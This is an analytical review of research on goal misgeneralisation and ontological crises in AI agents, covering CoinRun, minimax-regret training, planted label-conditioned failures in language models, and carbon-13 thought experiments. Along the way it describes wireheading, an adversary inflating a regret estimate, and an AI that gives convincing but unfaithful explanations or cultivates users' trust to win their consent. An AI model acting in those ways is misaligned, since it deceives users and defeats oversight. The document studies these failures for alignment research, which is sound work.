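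Agents also kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the training stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young built a small model of this process that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, including types of history it was not fitted to. So far the model covers only these mazes.

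### One choice between two pictures

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to repair the coin agent without giving it rewards in the new levels. They used ACE, the method that looks for two rules which fit the same labels but disagree on new data. The experiment went as follows:

1. An agent trained in the usual way, with the coin always at the right-hand end. This supplied examples of situations that earned a reward and situations that didn't. Each example consisted of the last two frames and a grey bar that encoded the agent's action.
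2. The agent explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right. The program saved the first 50 time steps of each, which makes at most 2,500 examples, all without rewards.
3. ACE produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin.
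5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

In a second version, the agent skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates. The researchers tested the trained agents on 50,000 further levels and compared them with a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right.

| Agent | Reward used in the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over moving right |
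|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | none | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | none | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, no human choice | average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, with human choice | chosen candidate | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Moving right collects more than half the coins by luck, so the last column is more informative. The standard agent's small gain may come only from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

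### Whether this solved the problem

ACE seems to improve results on the CoinRun challenge, but Armstrong and colleagues go too far when they write that it can "solve" it. The best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Some of those coins may have been out of reach, but no agent was trained on the true reward in the same kind of levels, so we don't know how close 71.70 per cent is to the best possible score.

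The comparison with the standard agent is also uneven, because only the ACE agents practised in the new levels. A fairer control would have given the standard agent another 100,000 steps there with "reach the right-hand end" as its reward. But I doubt that the extra practice explains most of the gain.

The extra steps are 0.05% of the original 200 million. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin that the standard agent had left at the wall. Hiding the coin, as Shah and colleagues did, would have measured this directly.

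Armstrong and colleagues also say that the method uses no new reward information. That is true of the version that averages the candidates, but the better version needed a person to choose between two pictures. If the person had chosen the other picture, the agent would have trained to run right. Averaging removes the need for that choice only when an agent can pursue both goals at once. If the delivery robot can't tell whether to bring a parcel to the mail room or keep it out, the average gives it no guidance.

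The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels adds an error of only about 0.2 points, but training with a new random seed could change the result by much more, as it did for the maze agents. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the experiment from the paper, which calls ACE proprietary and doesn't describe how it works. Daniels and colleagues published a description of ACE two years later.

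Armstrong and colleagues expect ACE to work on many similar problems because it is "model-agnostic", and they suggest that it could scale to a full solution. Their description of success in one test environment as "a good start" seems closer to the evidence. A method that works with any kind of network can still fail to find the right goal among its candidates. In the later classifier tests, ACE's success depended heavily on how often the two rules disagreed in the new data.

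### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The 2 per cent remedy works if the designer knows what to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, instead have an automatic adversary look for revealing levels. It searches for high *regret*, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

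Here V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximises the average return, while minimax-regret training minimises the largest regret.

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 99 of 100 mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner averages at least 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could produce this mouse. But when the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse's regret can be 1, the highest possible. The adversary would keep choosing such mazes until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

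Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal if the share of revealing levels is no larger than the training's margin of error. But they also prove that a policy within ε of the best on minimax regret falls at most ε short of the optimum under any mixture of the available levels.

In experiments on three grid games, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of levels to be revealing in two games and 1 per cent in the third. The regret-based methods mostly needed fewer. The strongest edited existing levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

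Outside such games, the best return is usually impossible to calculate, so the program has to estimate it. One estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. This estimate failed in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests and the wrong goal was to hoard keys. Levels with few chests revealed the wrong goal, but the agent rarely did well in them by chance, so their estimated regret was too low. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

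Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a regret estimate that is better at finding difficult levels, especially in large environments. Another approach estimates regret by comparing two agents, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a case in which the adversary pushed harder on one agent and made the task easier for the other, which raised the estimate without producing a fair test. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that even with exact regret, learning can stall when the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent can't reduce its regret any further. They give a refinement that lets learning continue.

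This approach requires a correct reward in the revealing levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. If a learned reward model also favoured the corner, a mouse that went there would have no measured regret, and the adversary would gain nothing by moving the cheese. ACE instead starts with images of the new levels but no rewards for them.

### Tests on language models

Recent tests on language models use short tasks instead of games. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that would generalise badly. They put the label "A" or "B" in front of each multiple-choice question and trained a small model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After this training, the model played each character about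 half the time.

Next, they rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model still had the knowledge it needed to answer B questions, but training had made it play Alice almost every time. The same pattern appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

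In a further test, the labels were years. After training on tasks labeled 2025, the model still underperformed on tasks labeled 2026 and 2027, and further training on the 2026 tasks did not fix its performance on the 2027 ones. Barzdukas and colleagues stress that natural failures may look quite different. Their experiments show that reward training can cause such a failure, but don't measure how often it happens in models that haven't been deliberately prepared for it.

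### Why behaviour may not reveal the goal

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the underlying problem formally. Training is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same best policies in every training environment. A training method that doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another may then produce an agent with either goal. This ambiguity resembles the feasible set of rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, but it concerns what the agent learned rather than what an observer inferred. More training of the same kind can't remove it. Developers need environments that separate the goals, a learning method that favours the right one, or evidence from inside the network.

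An agent's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical system that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the results of each. Doctors want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is fixed by a second drug. Two different internal models of the disease fit everything the system has done so far, but they would lead it to choose different treatments for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues prove when observers can at least rule out some choices. This tends to be easier if the new situation was common in the old data.

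Examining an agent's network can supply some of the missing evidence about what it learned. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the top-right corner. Across about 5,000 mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on features of the maze. The effect of some parts of the network on the agent's behaviour depended mainly on where the cheese was, so it is too simple to say that the agent learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese.

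Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found 122 components in a coding model that carry information about its next step. From these, they could usually describe the step correctly several tokens before the model started writing the code. When they copied the signal into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same operation there. But the prompt had listed the steps, so the researchers knew what to look for. Finding an unknown goal that differs from the instructions would be harder.

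Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. CoinRun easily meets this assumption because the coin was still a coin after it moved, and a person could recognise it in a picture.

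## Simulations in which the agent's world gains new structure

Hardly anyone has simulated the ontological crisis that de Blanc describes, which requires a bigger change than moving a coin. The closest experiment comes from cognitive science and adds a third dimension to an agent's flat world.

### A flat world with four shapes

*When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation based on Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* to make a philosophical distinction between two kinds of new experience measurable. Someone who knows avocados, raspberries and milkshakes can probably imagine an avocado-raspberry milkshake, but a colour-blind person can't work out what red looks like in this way and has to see it. The paper calls the second kind of experience *epistemically transformative*. In *Flatland*, the inhabitants of a plane see every object as a line,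 but they can recognise shapes by walking round them, because a circle looks equally wide from all sides while a square seems to widen and narrow.

The flat world is a ten-by-ten grid that contains a 2 × 2 square or one of three rectangles, measuring 2 × 4, 3 × 2 and 4 × 2. The agent must name the shape. It knows its own position and the direction it faces, but it sees only five binary values, which record whether the object appears in each of five segments of its view. Every move or turn has a reward of −0.10. A correct guess has a reward of 2,000 and a wrong one −1,000, and either ends the episode. A blind guess therefore averages 0.25 × 2,000 − 0.75 × 1,000 = −250, whereas an agent that takes 20 steps to look at the object and then guesses correctly gets 1,998.

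A planning program receives a complete description of the world and calculates the best action for each belief the agent might hold about the shape, so the agent does not learn by trial and error. Ongchoco and colleagues treat the resulting policy as the agent's knowledge, and changed the world in two ways to see how much of it remained useful. In one new world, the agent can jump out of the flat plane and look down, which gives it four new observations. In the other, the world stays flat but the grid grows to 12 by 12 cells.

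### Computing time and scrambled knowledge

The researchers started the planner from the old policy and measured how long it took to find a good policy for the new world. They couldn't interpret this time on its own, because one new world might be harder than the other, so they added a control agent with *scrambled knowledge*. It started with the same policy, except that they had randomly shuffled which action went with which belief. This gave the control the same amount of stored information to revise, with none of it useful.

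They first checked the measure in the original world by scrambling only part of the policy. The planner needed 18.48 seconds on average to repair a policy that was 75 per cent intact, 26.60 seconds when half was intact and 30.07 seconds when a quarter was. So computing time does rise as useful knowledge is lost. The main results, averaged over 1,000 runs each, were:

| New world | Starting from the old policy | Starting from the scrambled policy |
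|---|---|---|
| Third dimension | 6.70 seconds | 6.78 seconds |
| Larger plane | 8.35 seconds | 73.05 seconds |

The old policy made planning more than eight times faster on the larger plane. With the third dimension, planning times differed by 0.08 seconds, which could easily be due to chance.

The supposedly transformative change took the least time to master because, as Ongchoco and colleagues explain, looking down from above made the task easy. The agent only has to jump, look down and name what it sees, for a total of 2,000 − 0.20 = 1,999.80. They argue that only the comparison with the scrambled agent matters, not the total time. But when the planner finishes in under seven seconds whatever it starts from, old knowledge can save little time, which weakens the comparison. A three-dimensional task without this shortcut, such as one with shapes that all look the same from above, would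 have been a better test.

The old policy was probably still good enough to reach the goal, even though the old knowledge was no use for calculating the best new policy. An agent that never jumps sees the same things as before, so it should still be able to walk round the object and identify it. If that takes 20 steps, it gets 1,998 instead of 1,999.80.

### How the policies changed

Computing time doesn't reveal what the agent had to relearn, so the researchers also compared the policies directly. They converted each policy into probabilities of choosing each action and measured the difference for each belief by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

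KL(P, Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

Here P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of action a under the two policies. If an agent used to turn left and right equally often and now turns left 60 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. The researchers gave more weight to the places the agent visited often in 500 simulated episodes.

The weighted average was 0.024 for the third dimension and 0.004 for the larger plane. The six-to-one ratio is more informative than the figures, which depend on how much randomness the conversion allows. With the third dimension, the changes were largest near the edge of the grid, where the agent has the widest view of the object and spends much of its time. On the larger plane, they were largest in the middle. This comparison requires a belief in one world to have a counterpart in the other, which was easy to arrange because the researchers had built both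 worlds from the same grid.

Finally, they asked 50 people to imagine being a circle in Flatland and to compare the two new worlds. On average, people thought the three-dimensional world would be harder to imagine, change their actions more and be harder to describe to friends back home. The difference was weakest for imagination (p = 0.034), perhaps because participants already lived in three dimensions. These answers agree with the computed results, but they provide only modest support for the measure because people compared just two worlds.

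### The goal that the experimenters kept fixed

The agent in the Flatland study has the same goal in all three worlds. It earns 2,000 for naming the right shape, and the planner receives that rule together with the description of the new world. The study therefore measures whether a skill survives the change of world, but it can't show whether a goal would.

The third dimension is also only partly new, because the researchers' description of the flat world already included two layers of cells, though the agent couldn't reach the upper one. Adding the dimension changed the dynamics and the observations but not the number of states. Enlarging the plane did add states, and the old policy helped most in that case.

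The third dimension would put the goal in doubt only if it affected which answers are correct. Suppose the agent jumps up and finds that some of its "squares" are the bases of cubes and others are the bases of pyramids. It has always been rewarded for calling both squares. That history doesn't determine whether it should keep doing so or start to distinguish them, just as the diamond-maker's old goal didn't determine whether carbon-14 counts.

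Ongchoco and colleagues suggest that their framework could help distinguish experiences that add or replace a core value, such as becoming a parent, from those that merely develop one. They also propose simulating the loss of a dimension. That could be a harder test for a goal, since two shapes that the agent values differently might look identical afterwards.

Some newer agents revise both their idea of the goal and their model of the world. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents have to work out unfamiliar games. The system keeps hypotheses about the game's states, dynamics and reward, and revises them when it sees something useful or surprising. It also records the effects of each action on each type of object. If the same action has mixed effects in a game without chance, the system's description of the state must be missing a variable. For the delivery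 robot, wheels that sometimes slip on what looks like the same floor could reveal a difference between carpet and rubber mat. But this agent is trying to discover a goal fixed by the game's designers, and has no earlier goal to carry over into the new description.

### An agent that is allowed to walk about

*Immobile AI makes a move* (Armstrong, 2021) proposes an experiment that would test the goal itself. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world has a laser that can pick up and move objects. At first it can't walk or turn its head. Black cubes occasionally drop in front of it, and it earns a reward for moving them to the bottom right of its field of view, where another agent collects them. After training, the agent gains full mobility. It can explore and keep learning how the world works, but it receives no further information about its reward.

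As long as the head is still, a place in the view corresponds to the same direction in the world, so "bottom right of the view" and "where the next agent is waiting" fit the training rewards equally well. Once the agent can turn its head, the two descriptions can refer to different places. If a stationary cube is 10 degrees left of centre and the agent turns its head 30 degrees to the left, the cube appears 20 degrees right of centre.

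Armstrong names two obvious ways to extend the old reward. In the "ultra-conservative" extension, the agent returns to its original position, looks straight ahead and carries on as before. In the "wireheaded" extension, it arranges to see a black cube moving down and to the right, perhaps by turning its head. (*Wireheading* means taking control of the measurement of reward instead of achieving what the reward was meant to measure.) Armstrong also mentions that the agent is one of a chain of agents that move cubes across the map, which suggests a third extension, in which it gets cubes to the next agent by any route.

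| Behaviour | Ultra-conservative | Wireheaded | Pass cubes along the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves cubes with the laser from the old position | reward | reward | reward |
| Turns its head so that a cube drifts to the bottom right | no reward | reward | no reward |
| Walks over and takes a cube to the next agent | no reward | no reward | reward |

The agent experienced only the first row in training, so the old rewards can't distinguish between the columns. The conservative extension is safe here but wastes the agent's new abilities, and it would fail if the next agent in the chain moved.

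The project had four aims. The first was for the agent to adapt from its single viewpoint to the full world without anyone coding the transition by hand, which Armstrong calls a traditional ontology change. The second, which Armstrong considered the most important, was for the agent to generate several candidate rewards, including the conservative and wireheaded ones, possibly with a bonus for making them different. The third was to find out what the agent needs to pick the right reward, and the fourth was to analyse how the agent's internal features had changed.

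In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah compared the idea to inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. Shah warned that at least one attempt to scale up that method had proved difficult. Adam Gleave replied that the useful part is an explicit probability distribution over possible rewards, which other methods can also provide.

Armstrong does not seem to have published any results from this experiment, and he probably never ran it. He described his later proposal, *Generating multiple rewards and objectives*, as "a simpler version" of an earlier project. It moves the problem to CoinRun and to pictures of huskies and lions. In his 2022 interview with AXRP, he said his group had started with image classification because it seemed easiest and still aimed to extend the work to reinforcement learning. Armstrong and colleagues published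 their CoinRun paper in 2023.

These simpler experiments kept only the second aim. The CoinRun agent has to consider two goals, but it sees the same kind of picture before and after the coin moves. A lesson from the image work might still apply to the walking agent. Armstrong told AXRP that a picture contains hundreds of features that could explain its label, down to single curves of a digit, and that the unlabelled data determine which of them are worth separating. The walking agent would get unlabelled data by exploring, since it would see cubes shift across its view whenever it turned.

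In the same interview, Armstrong said that getting the right candidate at all was harder than choosing among candidates. He also hoped to exclude wireheading with a formula that needs little information about values, for instance one based on the fact that a wireheading agent affects only a small part of the world. He put the chance that such a formula exists at 40 per cent.

### Values defined over a person's own features

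The agent in Armstrong's proposal outgrows its own old view of the world. A similar mismatch arises between an AI system and the person who judges it, if the system represents the world in more detail than the person does. Lang and Forré (2025) analyse this case in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. The person's values are weights w on the person's own features, and each episode has a true value and an apparent one:

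true value = λ · w

person's evaluation = ε · w

λ lists how much of each feature the episode actually contains, and ε lists how much the person believes it contains after seeing only part of it. The learner's task is to infer the true values from the evaluations.

Suppose the delivery robot's manager gives 20 for a delivery and −5 for each time the robot crosses the carpet. In one episode, the robot delivers a parcel without touching the carpet, and the manager gives it 20. In another, it delivers a parcel and crosses the carpet twice, but the camera shows only one crossing, so the manager gives it 15. A learner that treats 15 as the second episode's true value overrates it. If the learner instead accounts for what the manager saw, it can infer from the two evaluations that the penalty is 5 per crossing, and that the second episode is really worth 20 − 10 = 10.

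If the camera never shows the carpet, both evaluations are 20 and fit any carpet penalty. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the true values can be recovered if and only if every change to the weights that preserves all the person's evaluations also preserves all the true values. In the first case, changing the carpet penalty changes an evaluation, so the condition holds. In the second, it changes only the true value of the second episode, so the condition fails. The feasible set again contains more than one answer, here because the person's view is limited.

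So far, the learner has to know the person's features and beliefs exactly, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré let the learner use its own, richer set of features, provided that set *covers* the person's. One way to guarantee this is a linear translation Φ that turns the learner's features into the person's, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened. If the robot distinguishes wool carpet from nylon carpet and the manager doesn't, Φ adds the two. The manager's penalty of 5 for carpet then becomes a penalty of 5 for each type, and the value of every episode stays the same. The learner can fit weights to its own features without knowing Φ, as long as the recovery condition also holds for those features.

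That proviso matters because a richer set of features is more likely to cover the person's features but also has more weights to determine. If the manager has only judged crossings of wool carpet, the feedback does not determine the penalty for nylon, even though the manager would never have thought of it as a separate question.

Lang and Forré illustrate the theory with worked examples but report no experiments. The examples include one about a person who misses a vulnerability in a piece of code and another about a two-by-two grid with a hand and a button. They suggest that in practice the richer features could come from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, adapted to mimic the person's beliefs, but they leave testing this to future work.

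The model also assumes that λ exists, meaning that every episode, however strange, contains a definite amount of each of the person's features. This is reasonable for a hidden carpet crossing or a missed vulnerability, because the person would recognise the problem if someone pointed it out. But when the shape turns out to be the base of a pyramid, λ would have to specify how much "square" it contains, and the person may never have decided that.

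## Whether small experiments can tell us about ontological crises

Nearly all the experiments so far have had a right answer that the researchers knew in advance. An agent in an ontological crisis may face a question that nobody has settled, such as whether the base of a pyramid counts as a square. The experiments therefore may not tell us anything about such a crisis.

### The same problem with missing labels

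Armstrong (2016), in *[Stub] Ontological crisis = out of environment behaviour?*, suggested that small experiments might tell us about ontological crises. An agent that discovers a flaw in its model of reality and an agent that leaves its training environment have both lost regular features of their world that they had learned to rely on. Armstrong describes both failures as "imperfect extrapolation from partial training data".

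A little notation makes the comparison more exact. Suppose an agent received reward rᵢ for each past event i. If it kept its sensor recordings, it can describe the same event in its new ontology, as yᵢ. A reward function R′ on the new ontology is then a candidate as long as

R′(yᵢ) = rᵢ for every past event i

This condition does not determine the reward for any new state that matches no past event. Similarly, the classifier's training data do not determine how it should label a cow in the desert. Methods that find several candidates and ask a person to choose could in principle work in both cases. A small world also lets researchers hide the true reward from the agent and measure how much of that reward the agent fails to obtain.

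In his AXRP interview, Armstrong said that how easily human values extend to extreme new environments is "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one". He wants experiments on pictures to help build a theory, which would then have to justify using a method on a powerful AI. He doesn't think success on pictures is enough to show that the method is safe. His precedent is physics, where imagining someone on a falling cannonball helped lead to relativity. But physicists could later check relativity against measurements, whereas a theory of how values should extend can be checked only against people's judgement.

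Armstrong's first attempt at a theory treats a world model as a set of features and the probabilities of their values. An old model of a gas might relate pressure, volume and temperature by the ideal gas law, while a new one might describe atoms bouncing around. Armstrong compares them by translating the new model's states into the old features and checking whether the predictions match. If they do, the new model only adds detail. They may not match if the gas contains different types of atom, in which case the old model was also slightly wrong.

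The framework is so general that, as Armstrong admits, it is easy to construct toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. To make one in which it succeeds easily, a researcher can start with the final concept and make the old concept an approximation of it. Many of the experiments resemble this because the researchers built or chose both worlds, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often extrapolation would succeed elsewhere. The framework also compares predictions, and two translations can make almost the same predictions but differ in what they treat as valuable.

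### The carbon-13 argument

Armstrong has also argued that the simplest toy models of ontology change are very unhelpful. His example is an agent that makes diamonds and has only ever encountered carbon-12. It then gets some carbon-13, whose atoms have one more neutron. The argument goes as follows:

1. In training, the agent learned that carbon-12 in a diamond structure is good, and that other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements are bad.
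2. One way to extend this is to treat carbon-13 like carbon-12. Another is to treat it like the other elements.
3. Both extensions fit all the training data.
4. A method that picks one of them must therefore be using an assumption that did not come from the data.
5. So the question of what the agent should do with carbon-13 has no answer, and no formula for ontology changes can supply one.

| Material | Training label | If all carbon counts | If only carbon-12 counts |
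|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-12, diamond structure | good | good | good |
| Carbon-12, other structure | bad | bad | bad |
| Another element | bad | bad | bad |
| Carbon-13, diamond structure | none | good | bad |

Armstrong thinks a more complex model would make the problem easier, because it could contain three sources of guidance. The first is a larger goal. If the agent makes diamonds for wedding rings, or to earn money for a company, it can check whether carbon-13 serves that purpose. The second is the agent's other goals, though Armstrong considers these only weak guidance. An agent that also likes beauty might accept carbon-13, while one obsessed with purity might reject it. The third is a preference, held by the agent or its designer, about how preferences should extend to new situations.

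Real diamonds illustrate his point. About 1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, so an agent trained on natural diamonds would have received rewards for stones that contained some. Those rewards would be inconsistent with a rule that rejects any stone containing carbon-13. The toy model leaves this evidence out, which makes it harder than reality in this respect.

### What the argument rules out

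The first four steps seem right, but they show only that researchers cannot score the agent's answer about carbon-13 if the experiment supplies just the old labels. Experiments can still be useful because researchers can supply more than those labels.

Suppose an agent makes diamonds for a customer and sees records of the customer's business as well as the usual labels. In one version of the experiment, the customer is a jeweller whose buyers care only about how a stone looks. In the other, the customer makes quantum sensors, which often work better in diamond with very little carbon-13. The diamond labels are identical in both versions, but the right answer about carbon-13 differs. An agent that gives the same answer both times is ignoring the larger goal. This experiment would still be tiny, and it would measure something Armstrong says matters.

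Researchers can also test preferences about preferences. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, imagined someone who has always wanted a higher bank balance. This history fits both the rule "higher is better" and the rule "higher is better until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and then lower is better". After that point the two rules are opposites, so an agent can't compromise between them. Armstrong replied that a designer could add a rule against values that reverse for no reason, and then test whether it works. People would have to judge the results, but they would probably agree in this case.

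Part of the diamond problem needs no guidance. LessWrong's page *ontology identification* suggests separating a formal part from the disputed cases. The formal part includes carrying the goal over to at least carbon-12 and finding the disputed cases so that the agent can ask about them. Both tasks have right answers in a toy model, where an agent fails if it loses track of carbon-12 or never notices that carbon-13 is disputed.

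The fourth step also applies to all machine learning. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *implications of automated ontology identification*, one commenter made a general version of the argument by constructing two settings with the same labelled examples but different right answers for some new case. The reply was that, if this argument held, statistical learning would be impossible. Someone who labels pictures of cats and dogs might have had another distinction in mind, but in practice classifiers usually learn the intended one. This is a good reply when the labeller knows which distinction they meant, as the person with the pictures does. But the diamond-maker's designer may never have thought about isotopes, and then there is no earlier intention for the agent to recover.

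Another commenter suggested that a system could label such cases "ambiguous" and choose plans that avoid them. This would work well for carbon-13, because the agent could use only carbon-12 and give up about 1 per cent of the available carbon. It works less well when the system can't identify which cases are ambiguous. The same discussion gives the example of a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs are intact, but it starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond, by contrast, is still a good diamond. Geometry alone doesn't show that mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond, so the system also needs information about what people want from each.

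I think Armstrong's argument therefore counts against looking for a universal formula and against experiments that remove everything except the old labels, but not against small experiments in general. In the interview, he recommended starting with the simplest *non-trivial* problem.

### Is conceptual change a distribution shift?

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) distinguishes distribution shift from conceptual change. A distribution shift is a statistical change, which engineers can in principle detect and correct by retraining on new data. In a conceptual change, the categories themselves change meaning. Spizzirri argues that retraining can't fix this because people express the new preference data in the old vocabulary. If that is right, experiments on rare backgrounds and moved coins concern a different problem from ontological crises, and so would larger versions of them.

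One of Spizzirri's examples is an AI system that learns to be "transparent", which during training means explaining its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, so transparency splits into clarity and faithfulness. He writes that the original training could not separate the two because the distinction did not exist yet. Consent splits in a similar way when users approve an assistant's actions only because it has cultivated their trust.

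Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but Armstrong's 2016 comparison suggests one. Clarity and faithfulness occurred together in training but not afterwards, as with the coin and the end of the level. A person who sees that a clear explanation is false can say that it isn't transparent. Although "transparent" is an old word, that judgement is a new label, and retraining on it would help. In practice, people often can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, but this is a limit on what they observe, not on their vocabulary.

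The examples also don't fully support the claim, because people knew long before anyone trained an AI system that a clear explanation could be false and that a trusted friend could manipulate them. Carbon isotopes would have been a better example, because a designer who knew only atomic physics could not have distinguished them.

Spizzirri has a point in such a case. New labels can still teach the system which rule to follow, so the learning problem has the same form as before. But the people who provide the labels must first decide what they value, and their answer may depend on who they are and how they are asked. Experiments on distribution shift skip this step because the researchers have already decided.

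Spizzirri also rejects preferences about preferences as a solution. They are values too, so people will disagree about them, and appealing to still higher preferences either goes on forever or stops at an arbitrary choice. This is a problem for anyone who wants a neutral answer for all of humanity. It matters less in an experiment, because the researchers can stipulate the higher preference and measure whether the agent follows it.

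His own proposal could be tested on a small scale. He calls a system *conceptually closed* if it can't revise its value concepts during operation without outside retraining. Researchers could give an agent a concept that later splits, and see whether the agent starts to represent the two halves separately. Methods that train several classifier heads already do a simple version of this, but they need another round of training.

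### Four questions for each kind of study

The table compares the studies with the crisis de Blanc describes. "Right answer" means that the set-up determines which behaviour or label is correct in the new situation. The entries describe typical studies, and most rows have exceptions.

| Kind of study | Who supplies the true goal? | Is there a right answer by construction? | Can the new representation express the old concept? | What information comes in besides the old data? |
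|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards under new dynamics, including identifiability theorems | Researchers, who hide it from the learner | Yes | Yes, the states are the same | The new dynamics, sometimes demonstrations in more environments |
| Compressed states | Researchers | Yes | Only if the merged states don't differ in reward | Usually rewards in the new task |
| Mappings between robot bodies | Researchers | Yes | Yes or nearly, because they chose similar pairs | Shared tasks, matched actions or timing |
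| Reward models with new images, objects or features | A simulator or people | Usually | Usually, sometimes after someone adds a feature | Reasons, corrections or a language model's knowledge |
| Reworded and translated text | People who compared the answers | Yes, if the meaning stays the same | Yes | Paraphrases and the base model's knowledge |
| Symbols with noisy perception | The designer of the task | Yes | Yes, every symbol has an instance | Rewards or labelled observations |
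| Classifiers with several heads | Researchers, who pick the intended feature | Yes | Yes | Unlabelled new cases, then a few labels |
| Game-playing agents, including CoinRun | The game's designers | Yes | Yes | Rewards in varied levels, or a person's choice between pictures |
| The Flatland study | Researchers, who give it to the planner | Yes | Yes | A full description of the new world |
| The immobile agent (proposed) | The designer | Only if the designer settles what the old reward meant | Yes, but in several ways | Exploration, perhaps answers from programmers |
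| An ontological crisis | Possibly nobody, beyond the old utility function | Not always | Unknown | New observations without utilities |

The rows differ most in the last column. Whenever an agent recovered the intended goal from ambiguous data, it had help from something besides the old data, even if only a built-in tendency to prefer one rule. This fits Armstrong's fourth step. A success is therefore evidence about a particular source of help, which an agent in an ontological crisis may not have.

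### What remains untested

No completed study in the table deliberately leaves the right answer open. Researchers could do this by giving an agent a case like carbon-13 and asking many people what it should do. They couldn't calculate an error, but they could measure whether the agent asks for help on the cases people disagree about and acts sensibly on the rest.

The experiments also rarely remove the old concept from the new representation. The combination lock experiment with the broken dial comes close, because the compressed states left out something the new goal required, but the researchers knew what was missing. Nobody tested whether an agent could notice by itself that its goal no longer referred to anything, instead of mapping the goal onto the nearest available object.

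Making an agent keep its old ontology would not safely avoid this. *Ontology identification* describes an imaginary agent that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamonds in the universe outside this computer. Its goal is well defined throughout, so a test that only checked for an undefined goal would miss the failure.

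An agent may depend on its old ontology to find its sources of guidance. An agent instructed to ask its programmers must first identify them. If it represents programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may be unable to identify them. The experiments don't test this problem because the person who answers questions or chooses between pictures is outside the agent's world, so a change in that world can't affect the agent's access to help.

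Finally, the researchers usually decide when the representation changes. They move the camera, replace the robot's body or add a dimension, then check whether the change damaged the learned reward or goal. If an agent changes its own representation during ordinary learning, researchers might not know when to check its goal.
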